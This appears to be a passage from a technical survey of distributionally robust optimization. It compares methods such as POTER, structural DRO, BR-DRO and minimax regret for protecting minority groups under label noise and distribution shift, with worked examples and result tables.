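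The matching step matters as well as the reference set. When Jo and colleagues weighted each image only by its distance from the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. A large cluster of common training images can lie near the same few reference images, and weighting by distance alone gives them all a high weight. Under POTER, they have to share the limited weight of those reference images.

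With random noise throughout the training set, the main competing method to POTER is KNN-RAD, which corrects each label by a vote among the most similar training examples and then retrains the network's last layer. At 30% noise on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 78.2% for POTER and 70.2% for KNN-RAD. END, a 2022 method that uses the network's uncertainty to find useful examples, reached 77.8% in its own paper's experiments, so POTER's lead over it is small. On CivilComments at 30% noise, POTER (63.1%), KNN-RAD (62.9%) and AFR (63.3%) performed about equally.

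### Wrong labels confined to the minority

Label noise may not be random, because people may mislabel unfamiliar cases more often, and those cases often belong to minorities. Jo and colleagues simulated this by flipping labels only in the minority groups: landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Minority labels flipped | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
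|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

When 60% of the minority-group labels in Waterbirds are wrong, only 144 of the 4,795 training labels are affected, or 3%. That overall noise rate would cause little concern, yet KNN-RAD misclassifies more than 90% of the birds in the worst group.

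Its voting step explains the collapse. Once most birds of a rare kind are mislabelled, mislabelled neighbours outvote the remaining correct labels, and the "correction" spreads the error to the whole group. Accuracy drops sharply before half the labels are flipped, probably because some of a bird's nearest neighbours are birds of the other type on the same background.

POTER avoids the vote by comparing each bird with reference birds that share its label. At 60% noise, about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their correct label. They resemble the reference waterbirds, so they keep a high weight. The other 34 are now labeled as landbirds, so POTER compares them with reference landbirds on water. They get a low weight because both the bird and the background differ.

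### The cost of a reference set

POTER can work with a small reference set. With about 60 images instead of 599, it still reached 89.8% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. But the experiment required more labelled images than that, because Jo and colleagues still used the full validation set of 1,199 images, with group labels, to choose the settings and the final network.

The reference labels need not be perfect either. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of them, about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were really landbirds, but worst-group accuracy fell only to 82.5%.

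Choosing the examples in the set requires judgement. Jo and colleagues used only minority examples when the noise was confined to minorities, but equal numbers of majority and minority examples in each class when it was spread over the whole training set. A practitioner may not know which kind of noise the data contain. The method also depends on features that capture the relevant difference. With features from a different pretrained network and no retuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.9%.

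POTER lowers average accuracy by about as much as Group DRO does. On clean data, its average accuracy was 92.7% on Waterbirds and 91.2% on CelebA, which is 4.6 and 3.7 points below ERM. It also has no guarantee on the trained classifier's risk, because the proofs cover only how the weights are computed.

POTER's hardest requirement is that someone must know which groups to include in the validation set. If a group is missing, its examples have no counterparts there, so POTER may give them the same low weight as mislabeled examples. Jo and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

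## How wide a range of shifts should the classifier guard against?

POTER can fail when nobody thought to include a group in the reference data. Every minimax method has a version of this problem, because someone has to decide which shifts the adversary may choose from. That decision defines the uncertainty set, whose size limits how far the data may shift and whose shape limits the kinds of shift allowed. A set that is too narrow leaves out shifts that will happen, while one that is too wide lowers accuracy by making the classifier guard against shifts that never will.

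### Average risk plus spread

When the adversary can change only the proportions of known groups, a formula from Hu and colleagues shows what the size of the set does. Let p_g be group g's share of the population, R_g the risk on that group and R the average risk. The adversary multiplies each share by a weight w_g. The new shares must still sum to 1, and a chi-squared limit δ restricts how uneven the weights can be:

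Σ p_g w_g = 1 and Σ p_g (w_g − 1)² ≤ δ

(This δ is twice the ρ used earlier for χ²-DRO.) The weights average 1, so the risk after the shift is

Σ p_g w_g R_g = R + Σ p_g (w_g − 1)(R_g − R)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √δ times the spread s of the group risks. The adversary reaches this maximum with w_g = 1 + √δ (R_g − R)/s, which gives

robust risk = R + √δ × s, where s = √( Σ p_g (R_g − R)² )

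The formula is exact as long as no weight comes out negative. For larger δ it overstates the risk.

In a population with groups of 90% and 10%, suppose classifier A errs on 5% of the large group and 35% of the small one, so its average error is 8% and its spread is 9 points. Classifier B errs on 10% and 15%, with an average of 10.5% and a spread of 1.5 points. The robust risks, in per cent, are 8 + 9√δ for A and 10.5 + 1.5√δ for B. They are equal when √δ = 1/3, so B has the lower robust risk once δ exceeds 1/9.

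| δ | Small group's share after the worst shift | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 1/9 | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| 9 | 100% | 35% | 15% |

At δ = 9 the adversary can put everyone in the small group, and the objective becomes that of Group DRO. Using the second column may be the easiest way to choose δ. A is the better choice for someone who is sure the small group will stay below a fifth of the population.

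The same choice determines how much a mistake on the small group counts relative to one on the large group. Per thousand people, B makes 20 fewer mistakes on the small group and 45 more on the large one. At δ = 1/9, each mistake on the small group counts 2.25 times as much as one on the large group, so the two changes offset each other.

Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both terms by cross-validation and adjusting δ until the balance is acceptable. But small groups make the spread look larger than it is. The twenty equally accurate groups of 50 in the earlier example would show a spread of about 5.5 points by chance.

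The groups matter because, if every example is its own group, the formula reduces to the earlier one for χ²-DRO under the 0–1 loss, in which the worst case depends only on the average error.

### Why a milder worst case did better on CelebA

In CVaR, α sets the size of the uncertainty set, and the guarantee for unlabelled groups holds only if α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data. On CelebA that share is about 0.8%. Zhai and colleagues tried several values of α while discarding the highest 1% of losses. For both forms of DORO, worst-group accuracy was highest at α = 0.25, about thirty times the smallest group's share, and lower at α = 0.3. Average accuracy generally rose with α.

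Wrong labels are one likely reason. If the 0.5% of portraits that may be mislabelled are not trimmed, they can receive up to 59% of the weight when α equals the group's true share, but at most 2% when α = 0.25.

A small α also makes the gradients noisy. Zhai and colleagues trained on batches of 400 portraits. With α set to the true share of blond men in the data, three or four portraits would determine each step, and many batches would contain no useful portrait of a blond man. At α = 0.25, about a hundred portraits contribute.

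The milder setting may also work partly by balancing the classes, which is known to help a great deal on CelebA. Blond people of either gender make up 15% of the training portraits, so a tail of 25% can include all of them, while a tail of 0.8% cannot.

But the guarantee is much weaker. At α = 0.25, a group making up 0.85% of the data could in principle have a loss 29 times the CVaR that training minimises. The good result on blond men was therefore an empirical finding about CelebA, and Zhai and colleagues needed group labels to discover it.

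### More data for a wider set

A wide uncertainty set can also slow down learning. The reason is that a loss too rare to appear in the sample may still dominate the worst case. Duchi and Namkoong study f-divergences in which f(t) grows like tᵏ for large t. A smaller k penalises large weights less, so it allows the adversary more. They prove that the gap between the trained model's worst-case risk and the lowest possible one shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor, in proportion to

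n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1)

For the chi-squared divergence, k is 2 and the rate is 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much at k = 1.5 and 32 times as much at k = 1.25. Matching lower bounds show that no method can improve on these rates in general. Even at k = 2, the radius matters because the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1 + 2ρ, which is 20 when ρ = 9.5.

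Guarding against a very wide set of shifts is not always harmful, though. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on features from a digit-recognition network, replacing a few of the handwritten training digits with typewritten ones. Their largest radius, ρ = 50, is just large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on a group that makes up 1% of the data.

| Typewritten share of training data | Error on typewritten digits, ERM | Error on typewritten digits, χ²-DRO |
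|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. Few of these digits are mislabeled, which is probably why such a large radius raised the error so little. The gains were uneven when the training data contained no typewritten digits, the minority group. Error on typewritten sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%, because an adversary that only reweights examples cannot add a missing group.

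In another test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, DRO did better than ERM both on average and on the hardest breed. The classifier could name five breeds for each picture. DRO raised the share of pictures with the right breed among the five from about 28% to 38% overall, and from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO acted here as a form of regularisation, so the ERM classifier was not a good one.

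They also propose two ways to choose k and ρ without labels for the groups of interest. The first sorts the training data by outcome, cuts them into five equal parts, holds out a fifth of each part, and picks the setting with the lowest held-out loss on the worst part. The second uses a small sample from any population known to be harder than average. In a simulated regression problem with a continuous range of groups, a hundred examples from a moderately rare group were enough to choose a setting that also did well on a group absent from training, with little harm to average performance.

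Both are heuristics. The first suits regression better, because sorting by outcome when there are only two classes produces little more than the classes themselves. It would not reveal that a Waterbirds classifier fails on unusual backgrounds.

### Letting only group proportions change

CVaR and χ²-DRO allow any set of examples to become the worst case. Hu and colleagues' structural DRO removes most of this freedom by making the adversary give every example in a group the same weight. The user groups the training data by class, sub-category, or time and place of collection. Group DRO is the version with no limit on the group weights.

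Each training step computes the average loss on every group, finds the adversary's weights, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Under a chi-squared limit, the weights come directly from the formula above. Under a KL limit, they are proportional to exp(R_g/γ), and a binary search finds the γ at which the KL divergence equals the limit.

Hu and colleagues ran this method in the same twelve comparisons, in most of which unstructured DRO had done worse than ERM. They measured the shifted error as before, with a KL limit of 0.5.

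| Dataset and grouping | Ordinary error, ERM → structural DRO | Shifted error, ERM → structural DRO |
|---|---|---|
| blood, classes | 22.4% → 33.4% | 62.3% → 36.7% |
| adult, classes | 15.3% → 18.7% | 30.4% → 19.1% |
| fourclass, classes | 24.0% → 27.2% | 36.9% → 29.5% |
| phishing, classes | 6.1% → 6.0% | 7.6% → 6.5% |
| 20newsgroups, classes | 28.9% → 34.7% | 44.1% → 40.0% |
| satimage, classes | 25.2% → 32.2% | 39.5% → 39.6% |
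| letter, classes | 14.3% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 22.5% |
| MNIST, classes | 10.0% → 12.7% | 14.4% → 13.8% |
| 20newsgroups, sub-categories | 19.0% → 23.3% | 35.6% → 31.1% |
| satimage, sub-categories | 36.4% → 40.7% | 62.1% → 50.5% |
| letter, sub-categories | 17.5% → 34.2% | 52.1% → 43.0% |
| MNIST, sub-categories | 13.3% → 17.3% | 22.6% → 19.9% |

Structural DRO had a lower shifted error than unstructured DRO in every comparison, and a lower one than ERM in all but one. In ten of the twelve results, it traded higher ordinary error for lower shifted error relative to ERM. On phishing, shifted error fell with no rise in ordinary error. On satimage, grouped by class, ordinary error rose by seven points and shifted error did not improve.

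Confining the adversary to real groups made the protection work, but ordinary error still rose, and the benefit varied widely. On adult, ordinary error rose by 3.4 points and shifted error fell by 11.3, while on MNIST, grouped by class, ordinary error rose by 2.7 points and shifted error fell by only 0.6. Structural DRO also had a higher ordinary error than unstructured DRO in ten of the comparisons.

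The size of the set explains part of the lost accuracy. A KL divergence of 0.5 lets the adversary raise a group from 10% of the population to almost half. In the example with two Gaussian classes, this would move the cut nearly all the way to the full minimax rule. The test also favoured the method, because the shift had the same form and size as the one it had trained for. Structural DRO does not protect against changes within a group, or against shifts in a group that cuts across those on the list.

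### Groups that simple features can describe

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) considers a range of shifts between listed groups and arbitrary sets of examples. It assumes that simple features, such as the background or the lighting, define the groups that matter within each class, so its adversary may pick only groups with a short description. "Bitrate" refers to the amount of information needed to specify the adversary's choice, given a fixed prior over possible choices.

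The adversary in this method, BR-DRO, is a small model of its own. It receives the main network's last-layer features for an example together with the recorded label, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − η) wᵢ − β × (complexity of the adversary)

where η is a loss threshold and β sets the strength of the constraint. In one version the adversary is linear, and the complexity term is the squared size of its parameters. In the other it is a network with one hidden layer, which must pass its information about each example through a noisy code, and the complexity term is the KL divergence between that code and pure noise. Training alternates between the two models:

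1. Draw a batch and compute the main network's features and losses.
2. Update the main network to lower the losses, weighted by the adversary's current output.
3. Update the adversary to raise its own objective.

Without the complexity term, the best weights are 1 for every loss above η and 0 for the rest, as in CVaR. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, with η = 0.5, selecting the 20 mislabelled examples would add 20 × 3.5 = 70 to the sum and selecting the 50 minority examples would add 25, so an unconstrained adversary selects both groups. But if the mislabelled examples look just like the 930 ordinary ones, a simple rule cannot separate them, and an adversary constrained by the complexity term has to select all 950 or none. Selecting all 950 would change the sum by 70 − 372 = −302, so this adversary selects only the minority examples.

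On data without added noise, the method compares with others as follows. "Class balancing" gives the classes equal total weight and does nothing else.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 97.1% | 46.9% | 95.4% | 57.2% | 92.3% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 96.3% | 64.7% | 82.2% | 60.2% | 92.3% |
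| Class balancing | 85.8% | 93.7% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% |
| JTT | 86.6% | 93.2% | 81.3% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 90.8% |
| BR-DRO, linear adversary | 86.4% | 93.8% | 80.4% | 87.7% | 68.9% | 91.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 70.0% | 88.5% |

On CelebA, BR-DRO beat CVaR by 15.7 points on the worst group and by 5.5 on average, so much of CVaR's loss in average accuracy there was unnecessary. On the other two datasets, BR-DRO improved on CVaR's worst-group accuracy but lost one to three points of average accuracy. Class balancing, a simpler method, came within about a point of BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy on every dataset, although its average accuracy on CelebA was lower. On clean data, class balancing therefore achieves most of BR-DRO's advantage over ERM without an adversary.

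The evidence for BR-DRO is stronger on noisy data. With randomly flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, it had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and CVaR. In a synthetic dataset, JTT gave most of its extra weight to mislabelled points and memorised them. BR-DRO's adversary was restricted to a few features, so it gave extra weight only to the minority, and the classifier learned the right rule. The adversary also identified the true minority in Waterbirds and CelebA more precisely than JTT or CVaR did.

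This argument has a gap, because scattered label errors can form a simple group when one class is much larger than another. The adversary sees the recorded label, so it can treat each class separately. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks ordinary among all the images, but its background is unusual among recorded waterbirds. "Recorded waterbird on land" is a very short description, and at 10% noise these mislabelled landbirds make up 87% of the examples that fit it. The method's advantage over JTT suggests that this problem does not ruin its performance.

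BR-DRO does not protect minorities that have no simple description in the network's features. It also helps little with other kinds of shift. On FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use, its accuracy on the worst region was 32.3%, against 32.4% for ERM. On Camelyon17, which tests on tissue images from new hospitals, it averaged 71.2% against 70.6%, a difference within the noise, though it avoided CVaR's loss of almost four points. Like the other methods, it needs some group labels in the validation data to set β and η.

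### Allowing for change inside a group

Other recent work widens the set of shifts instead. Group DRO assumes that the training examples from each group are representative of it, which may not be true when a group has only a few dozen examples.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose the mixture of groups and also alter the examples within each group. For each example, the adversary uses gradient ascent to search for a nearby point with a high loss, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance moved. They tested this on census records of 47,621 people, using a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000. The six groups combined race (White, Black, other) with income. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural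 mix.

| Method | Mean of the six group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertainty inside groups | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Both columns improve over Group DRO, though the worst-group figure varied by about six points between runs. Konti and colleagues call the first column average accuracy, but other papers in this literature call it unbiased accuracy. The two measures differ greatly here. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody would have an unbiased accuracy of 50% but would be correct for 75.8% of the people. The table therefore cannot show whether protecting against shifts within groups raised or lowered accuracy on the population.

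Shen and colleagues report average accuracy in their 2026 work on learned limits for each group. They built test sets in which the minority itself changes. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training and validation data but all wear them in the test data. In CivilComments, the toxic comments that mention black people never mention white people in training but always do in the test. In the table, HDRO is the earlier method, which sets the limits with a formula.

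| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2% | 92.7% | 34.8% | 87.8% |
| HDRO | 72.4% | 91.4% | 40.8% | 88.0% |
| New training method, no uncertainty inside groups | 77.0% | 90.1% | 57.9% | 79.1% |
| New training method, learned limit for each group | 82.8% | 90.1% | 57.4% | 78.5% |

On CelebA, the full method gained 23.6 points over Group DRO in worst-group accuracy and lost 2.6 points of average accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on CivilComments, where it gained 22.6 points on the worst group and lost 9.3 points of average accuracy.

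The method in the third row has no protection against shifts inside groups, yet it achieves three quarters of the full method's improvement on CelebA and all of it on CivilComments. This suggests that most of the gains come from the training procedure the two methods share, which fits most of the network to the worst-group loss on the validation set and only the last layer to the training set. The validation examples therefore serve as additional training data. The learned limits themselves seem to have added nothing on CivilComments and 5.8 points on CelebA, where averages over three runs varied by three or four points.

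These methods cover only small changes to the training examples, whether in the inputs or in the network's features. They do not cover a new kind of group member who resembles none of the old ones, or any group that nobody listed.

### Penalising extreme group weights

Even with the right groups, an adversary without a limit on the weights can overreact. A tiny difference in loss is enough for it to put all the weight on one group. A penalty on uneven weights prevents this:

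minimise over θ: max over q of { Σ q_g R_g(θ) − λ KL(q ‖ u) }

where q holds the group weights and u gives every group the same weight. The best q_g is proportional to exp(R_g/λ). As λ shrinks to zero, all the weight goes to the worst group, and as λ grows, the weights become equal.

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to speech recognition in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*. They pre-trained a network on unlabelled recordings by hiding segments of sound and having it predict a code for each one. The codes come from a random codebook, and some codebooks produce a better training task than others, so they used four at once and treated each as a group.

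At one point in training without the penalty, the four losses were 3.31, 3.31, 3.29 and 3.35, and the last codebook had all the weight. With the penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 23% and 28%. The table gives the share of words the finished systems got wrong, averaged over five languages.

| Weighting of the four codebooks | Average word error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
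| Adversary, no penalty (λ = 0) | 9.1% |
| Adversary, λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 8.4% |
| Adversary, λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

A moderate adversary did better on average than either no adversary or an unrestrained one. This shows that guarding against the strictest worst case can lower average performance even when no group contains outliers. The groups here are versions of a training task rather than kinds of people, so the result is not evidence about whether a penalty protects a minority.

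Shen and colleagues also penalise uneven group weights, using squared distance from equality, and learn the strength of the penalty from validation data. In their theory, a stronger penalty moves the solution away from the true worst case but makes it less sensitive to the particular training sample, which matters most when the smallest group is tiny. In a version for data with few group labels, replacing a fixed penalty with a learned one raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.3% to 76.7% and lowered the average from 92.5% to 92.2%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.2 points and the average fell by 1.1. Much of each change could be due to chance, since the CelebA worst-group results varied by three to five points between runs and the CivilComments averages by one to two.

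The target of the penalty matters as much as its strength. Both methods pull the weights towards equality between groups, which differs greatly from ordinary training (ERM) when the groups differ in size. With groups of 90% and 10%, equal weights give classifier A a risk of 20% and classifier B a risk of 12.5%, so both methods select B however strong the penalty is. For a strong penalty to lead back to ERM, and to A, the designer has to replace the equal weights u with the groups' actual shares of the population.

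## Should each group be judged against the best error achievable on it?

Limiting or penalizing the group weights weakens the adversary, but the method still compares groups by their raw error. This is misleading when one group is harder to classify than another. Suppose the lowest error any available classifier can achieve is 31% on group A, perhaps because the group's labels are noisy or its records omit important information, and 2% on group B. A developer is choosing between two classifiers. For each classifier, the last column shows the larger of the two gaps between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group.

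| | Error on A | Error on B | Highest error | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 32% | 2% | 32% | 1 point |
| Classifier 2 | 31% | 12% | 31% | 10 points |

Group DRO minimises the highest error, so it selects classifier 2. If the groups are equally large, this choice adds ten mistakes on group B for every one it avoids on group A, and average error rises from 17% to 21.5%. Minimising the largest gap selects classifier 1.

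### Regret in place of risk

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the lowest achievable loss before taking the worst case. With R_P(f) for the expected loss of classifier f under distribution P, the learner solves

minimise over f: max over P in U of { R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′) }

The quantity in braces is the regret, or excess risk. The benchmark f′ comes from the same set of models as f, so it is the best available model for that distribution, but it may still be far from perfect.

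Their example has two distributions of a single number. The number is always 0.1 under the first, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. The learner must choose between two guesses of the mean, and the loss is the squared error.

| Guess | Loss on first | Loss on second | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

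DRO picks 0.6, although 0.3 is closer to the two true means (0.1 and 0.5) taken together. The second distribution's variance adds 0.25 to the loss of any guess on it. This makes it the worst case for both guesses, so the first distribution has no effect on DRO's choice.

Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for classifiers trained on n examples. If no distribution in the set gives an example more than B times its ordinary weight, then with high probability

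highest regret of the trained model ≤ lowest possible highest regret + O(B/√n)

For squared loss and a convex set of models, the last term improves to O(B/n). The guarantee is useful only if a single classifier can come close to the lowest achievable error on every distribution, since otherwise the first term is large. Rare groups also weaken the guarantee by making B large. If one distribution is a group that makes up 1% of the data, B is 100, and B/√n falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10,000.

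Judging a group by its regret instead of its error makes no difference when every member has the same label. A classifier that always gives that label makes no mistakes on the group, so the group's lowest achievable error is zero and its regret equals its error. This applies to the minimax rule for the two Gaussian classes and, if the labels are correct, to the usual groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. The choice matters for groups whose members have different labels, such as patients of a certain age.

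Whether to minimise error or regret also matters when the adversary chooses among mixtures of classes, a case Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues studied in 2007. Suppose the rare Gaussian class will make up between 10% and 25% of cases. Minimising the highest error puts the cut at 0.55, which leaves accuracy 1.7 points below the best possible if the share stays at 10%. Minimising the highest regret puts the cut at about 0.79, which keeps the error within half a point of the lowest possible at every share in the range.

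### Where raw loss makes the better choice

Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with two distributions and three classifiers to their method. The third classifier's loss on the first distribution is slightly above 0.5, here 0.51.

| Classifier | Loss on first | Loss on second | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

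Minimax regret picks classifier 2, which is better than classifier 3 by 0.01 on the first distribution and worse by 0.5 on the second. DRO picks classifier 3, which is arguably the right choice according to Agarwal and Zhang.

This happens because of classifier 1, which sets a benchmark of zero on the first distribution but is useless on the second, so neither criterion would select it. Without it, the lowest loss on the first distribution would be 0.5, the highest regret of classifier 3 would fall to 0.01, and minimax regret would pick classifier 3 too. So a model that nobody would use can affect which of two others is chosen. Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases when the best models for different distributions differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. A developer can check for this by testing each group's best model on the other groups.

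Regret is therefore the better criterion when groups differ mainly in noise that no classifier can remove, and when one classifier can do nearly as well on each group as a model built only for that group. Raw loss is better when the benchmarks come from specialised models that fail on other groups, or when people in the worse-off group have a stronger claim to any improvement. Someone who prefers classifier 2 in the opening example must think that avoiding one mistake on group A justifies ten more on group B.

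### Calibrated DRO

Risk and regret are two settings of a more general formula. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, subtract a calibration constant r_g from the loss R_g of each group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of { R_g(θ) − r_g }

Subtracting the same constant from every group's loss gives Group DRO, and subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss gives minimax regret. Sagawa and colleagues' correction for small groups adds C/√n_g to the loss, which amounts to subtracting a negative constant. For regression, the constant can also be the variance of the outcome in each group. Minimising the largest difference then maximises the smallest share of variance explained in any group, provided the outcomes are on a common scale.

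Słowik and Bottou prove that the constants matter more than the minimax form. Any local minimum of the average loss on any mixture of the groups is also a local minimum of a calibrated DRO problem whose constants are that classifier's own group losses. Otherwise, a nearby classifier with a lower maximum would have a lower loss on every group, and hence on the mixture. Even an ordinary ERM classifier that neglects a minority therefore solves some minimax problem, because the constants can be set to allow for the minority's high loss.

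In their example of why equal constants can be wrong, one group's data come from bad cameras. That group's loss stays higher than the other groups' losses whatever the classifier does, so Group DRO optimises for that group alone. Performance on it improves slightly, while performance on all the other groups falls almost to the same level.

Calibration is harder for adversarial training. A broad set of perturbations may include some that would confuse a person, and these need their own constants so that they don't dominate the worst-case loss. But there are infinitely many perturbations, so nobody can find the best achievable loss for each.

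### Does regret excuse poor service?

Subtracting the achievable loss can make bad treatment look acceptable. If group A's 31% error comes from bad cameras, classifier 1 still has a regret of only one point on that group. A company that reports only regret will then seem to serve both groups well, even though it could have bought better cameras and people in group A get the wrong answer almost a third of the time.

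In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, an earlier version of their paper, Słowik and Bottou (2021) recommend that the developer first find the best performance achievable on each group in isolation and decide whether it is acceptable. If any group's result is unacceptable, there is no point in using DRO, because no shared classifier can do better on a group than the best model for that group. The developer should instead find out why the model does badly there and improve the data or the model. Once every group's best result is acceptable, the developer should train a shared classifier, using those results as the calibration constants. Finally, the developer should run a trial deployment and examine the worst cases for signs of a group missing from the list.

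This is a good answer for training, because group DRO would not repair the cameras either, and trying to push group A's error below 32% would only harm group B. But the answer depends on someone actually making the first decision, and the regrets don't show whether anyone has. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a classifier should therefore see the raw errors as well as the regrets.

The benchmark can also get worse over time. Słowik and Bottou describe voice assistants that struggle with some accents. Speakers with those accents become discouraged and use the assistant less, so they supply less data. The best model a developer can train for them may then become less accurate, and the assistant's regret on that group could stay small while its errors increase.

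### Computing the regret classifier

The obvious procedure is to train a separate model on each group to estimate the lowest loss achievable on that group, then run Group DRO with these estimates subtracted from the group losses. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, each classifier's computed highest regret is also within δ of its true value. The selected classifier's true highest regret is therefore at most 2δ above the lowest possible.

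Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a full ERM problem at every step, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces these ERM problems with small stochastic steps. For convex losses and m groups, running each stage for T steps reduces the error to the order of √(log m / T). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to m, which is close to the best possible rate.

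The two-stage version needs a fixed T and has no usable classifier until the second stage. Zhang and colleagues therefore also run the stages together. Each new example updates its group's own model, and the difference between the shared model's loss and the group model's loss on that example updates the group weights. The early benchmarks are too high, but they improve quickly enough to keep nearly the same rate. A further version handles groups of different sizes. Under suitable conditions, the excess risk on group i shrinks in proportion to (log m)/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of examples in that group, so a small group does not slow progress on the large ones.

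*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* deals with data from many sources, such as records from hundreds of kidney transplant centres. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) compute each group's lowest training loss once. At each later step, with dₖ for the current regret on group k and ∇ₖ for the gradient of its loss, they choose the weights γ that solve

max over γ of Σₖ γₖ dₖ − (1/(2L)) ‖Σₖ γₖ ∇ₖ‖²

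and move the parameters against the weighted gradient. L limits how fast the gradients can change. The formula finds the step that most reduces a local estimate of the highest regret, and it avoids jumping between groups that are tied for worst. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

Mo and colleagues also treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups. This extends the guarantee to unseen groups that resemble the observed ones, which is more plausible with hundreds of transplant centres than with four groups of portraits.

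### When a group is too small to set its own benchmark

Estimates of the lowest loss are least reliable for small groups, and they can be wrong in either direction.

The estimate of a group's best achievable loss is too low if it comes from training examples that the network has memorised. Subtracting an estimate near zero barely changes the raw loss, so the method becomes nearly the same as Group DRO for the groups where noise was the problem.

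An estimate of a small group's best achievable error is usually too high if it comes from training a model on that group alone and testing it on new examples. A network trained only on the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset and a similar number of landbirds would probably do worse on new pictures than one also trained on the other 4,700 images. The benchmark would then be too lenient, and the adversary would ignore a group that a shared model could classify much more accurately.

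Słowik and Bottou suggest also training on data from the other groups. The developer gives the group of interest weight 1 and the other groups a smaller weight, and tunes that smaller weight for the best validation performance on the group of interest. If a shared classifier later beats the benchmark, its result becomes the new benchmark.

This still requires enough validation examples. In the opening example, minimax regret switches to classifier 2 if the estimate of group A's lowest error falls below 22%, nine points below the true value. With 50 fresh examples, the standard error of that estimate is 6.5 points, so chance alone would cause the switch about one time in twelve, even if the two classifiers' own errors were known exactly. Measuring the benchmark model and the classifiers on the same examples reduces the problem, because they will get many of the same noisy cases wrong, and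 those mistakes cancel when one error is subtracted from the other.

### Removing the noise without a model for each group

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid the separate benchmark models. Their method starts from a property of squared loss. If h(x) is the model's output and h₀(x) is the true average label for input x, then

E[(h(x) − Y)²] = E[(h(x) − h₀(x))²] + average variance of the labels

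The model cannot change the lowest loss achievable on a group, but this minimum differs between groups and can determine which group has the highest loss. Minimising the highest regret removes this minimum by subtracting it from each group's loss.

The method removes it in another way. For each group, an adversary looks for a function f of the input that predicts the model's errors:

max over f of E[2(Y − h(x)) f(x) − f(x)²]

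Noise in Y can't be predicted from x, so it averages out. The best f is h₀ − h, and the maximum is the squared distance between the model and the truth. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 for a group in which half the labels are 1 at random. Its squared loss is 0.25, but the adversary's score is 0 because all of that loss comes from noise. If the model outputs 0.3 for a group in which a tenth of the labels are 1, its loss is 0.13 and the adversary's score is 0.04. The second group is therefore worse by this measure, even though its raw loss is lower.

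In theory, each group still needs its own adversary, but for neural networks Hastings and colleagues use a single adversary network that also receives the group's identity. If this network has enough capacity to memorise individual labels, it can fit the noise in the training data, and the measure turns back into raw loss.

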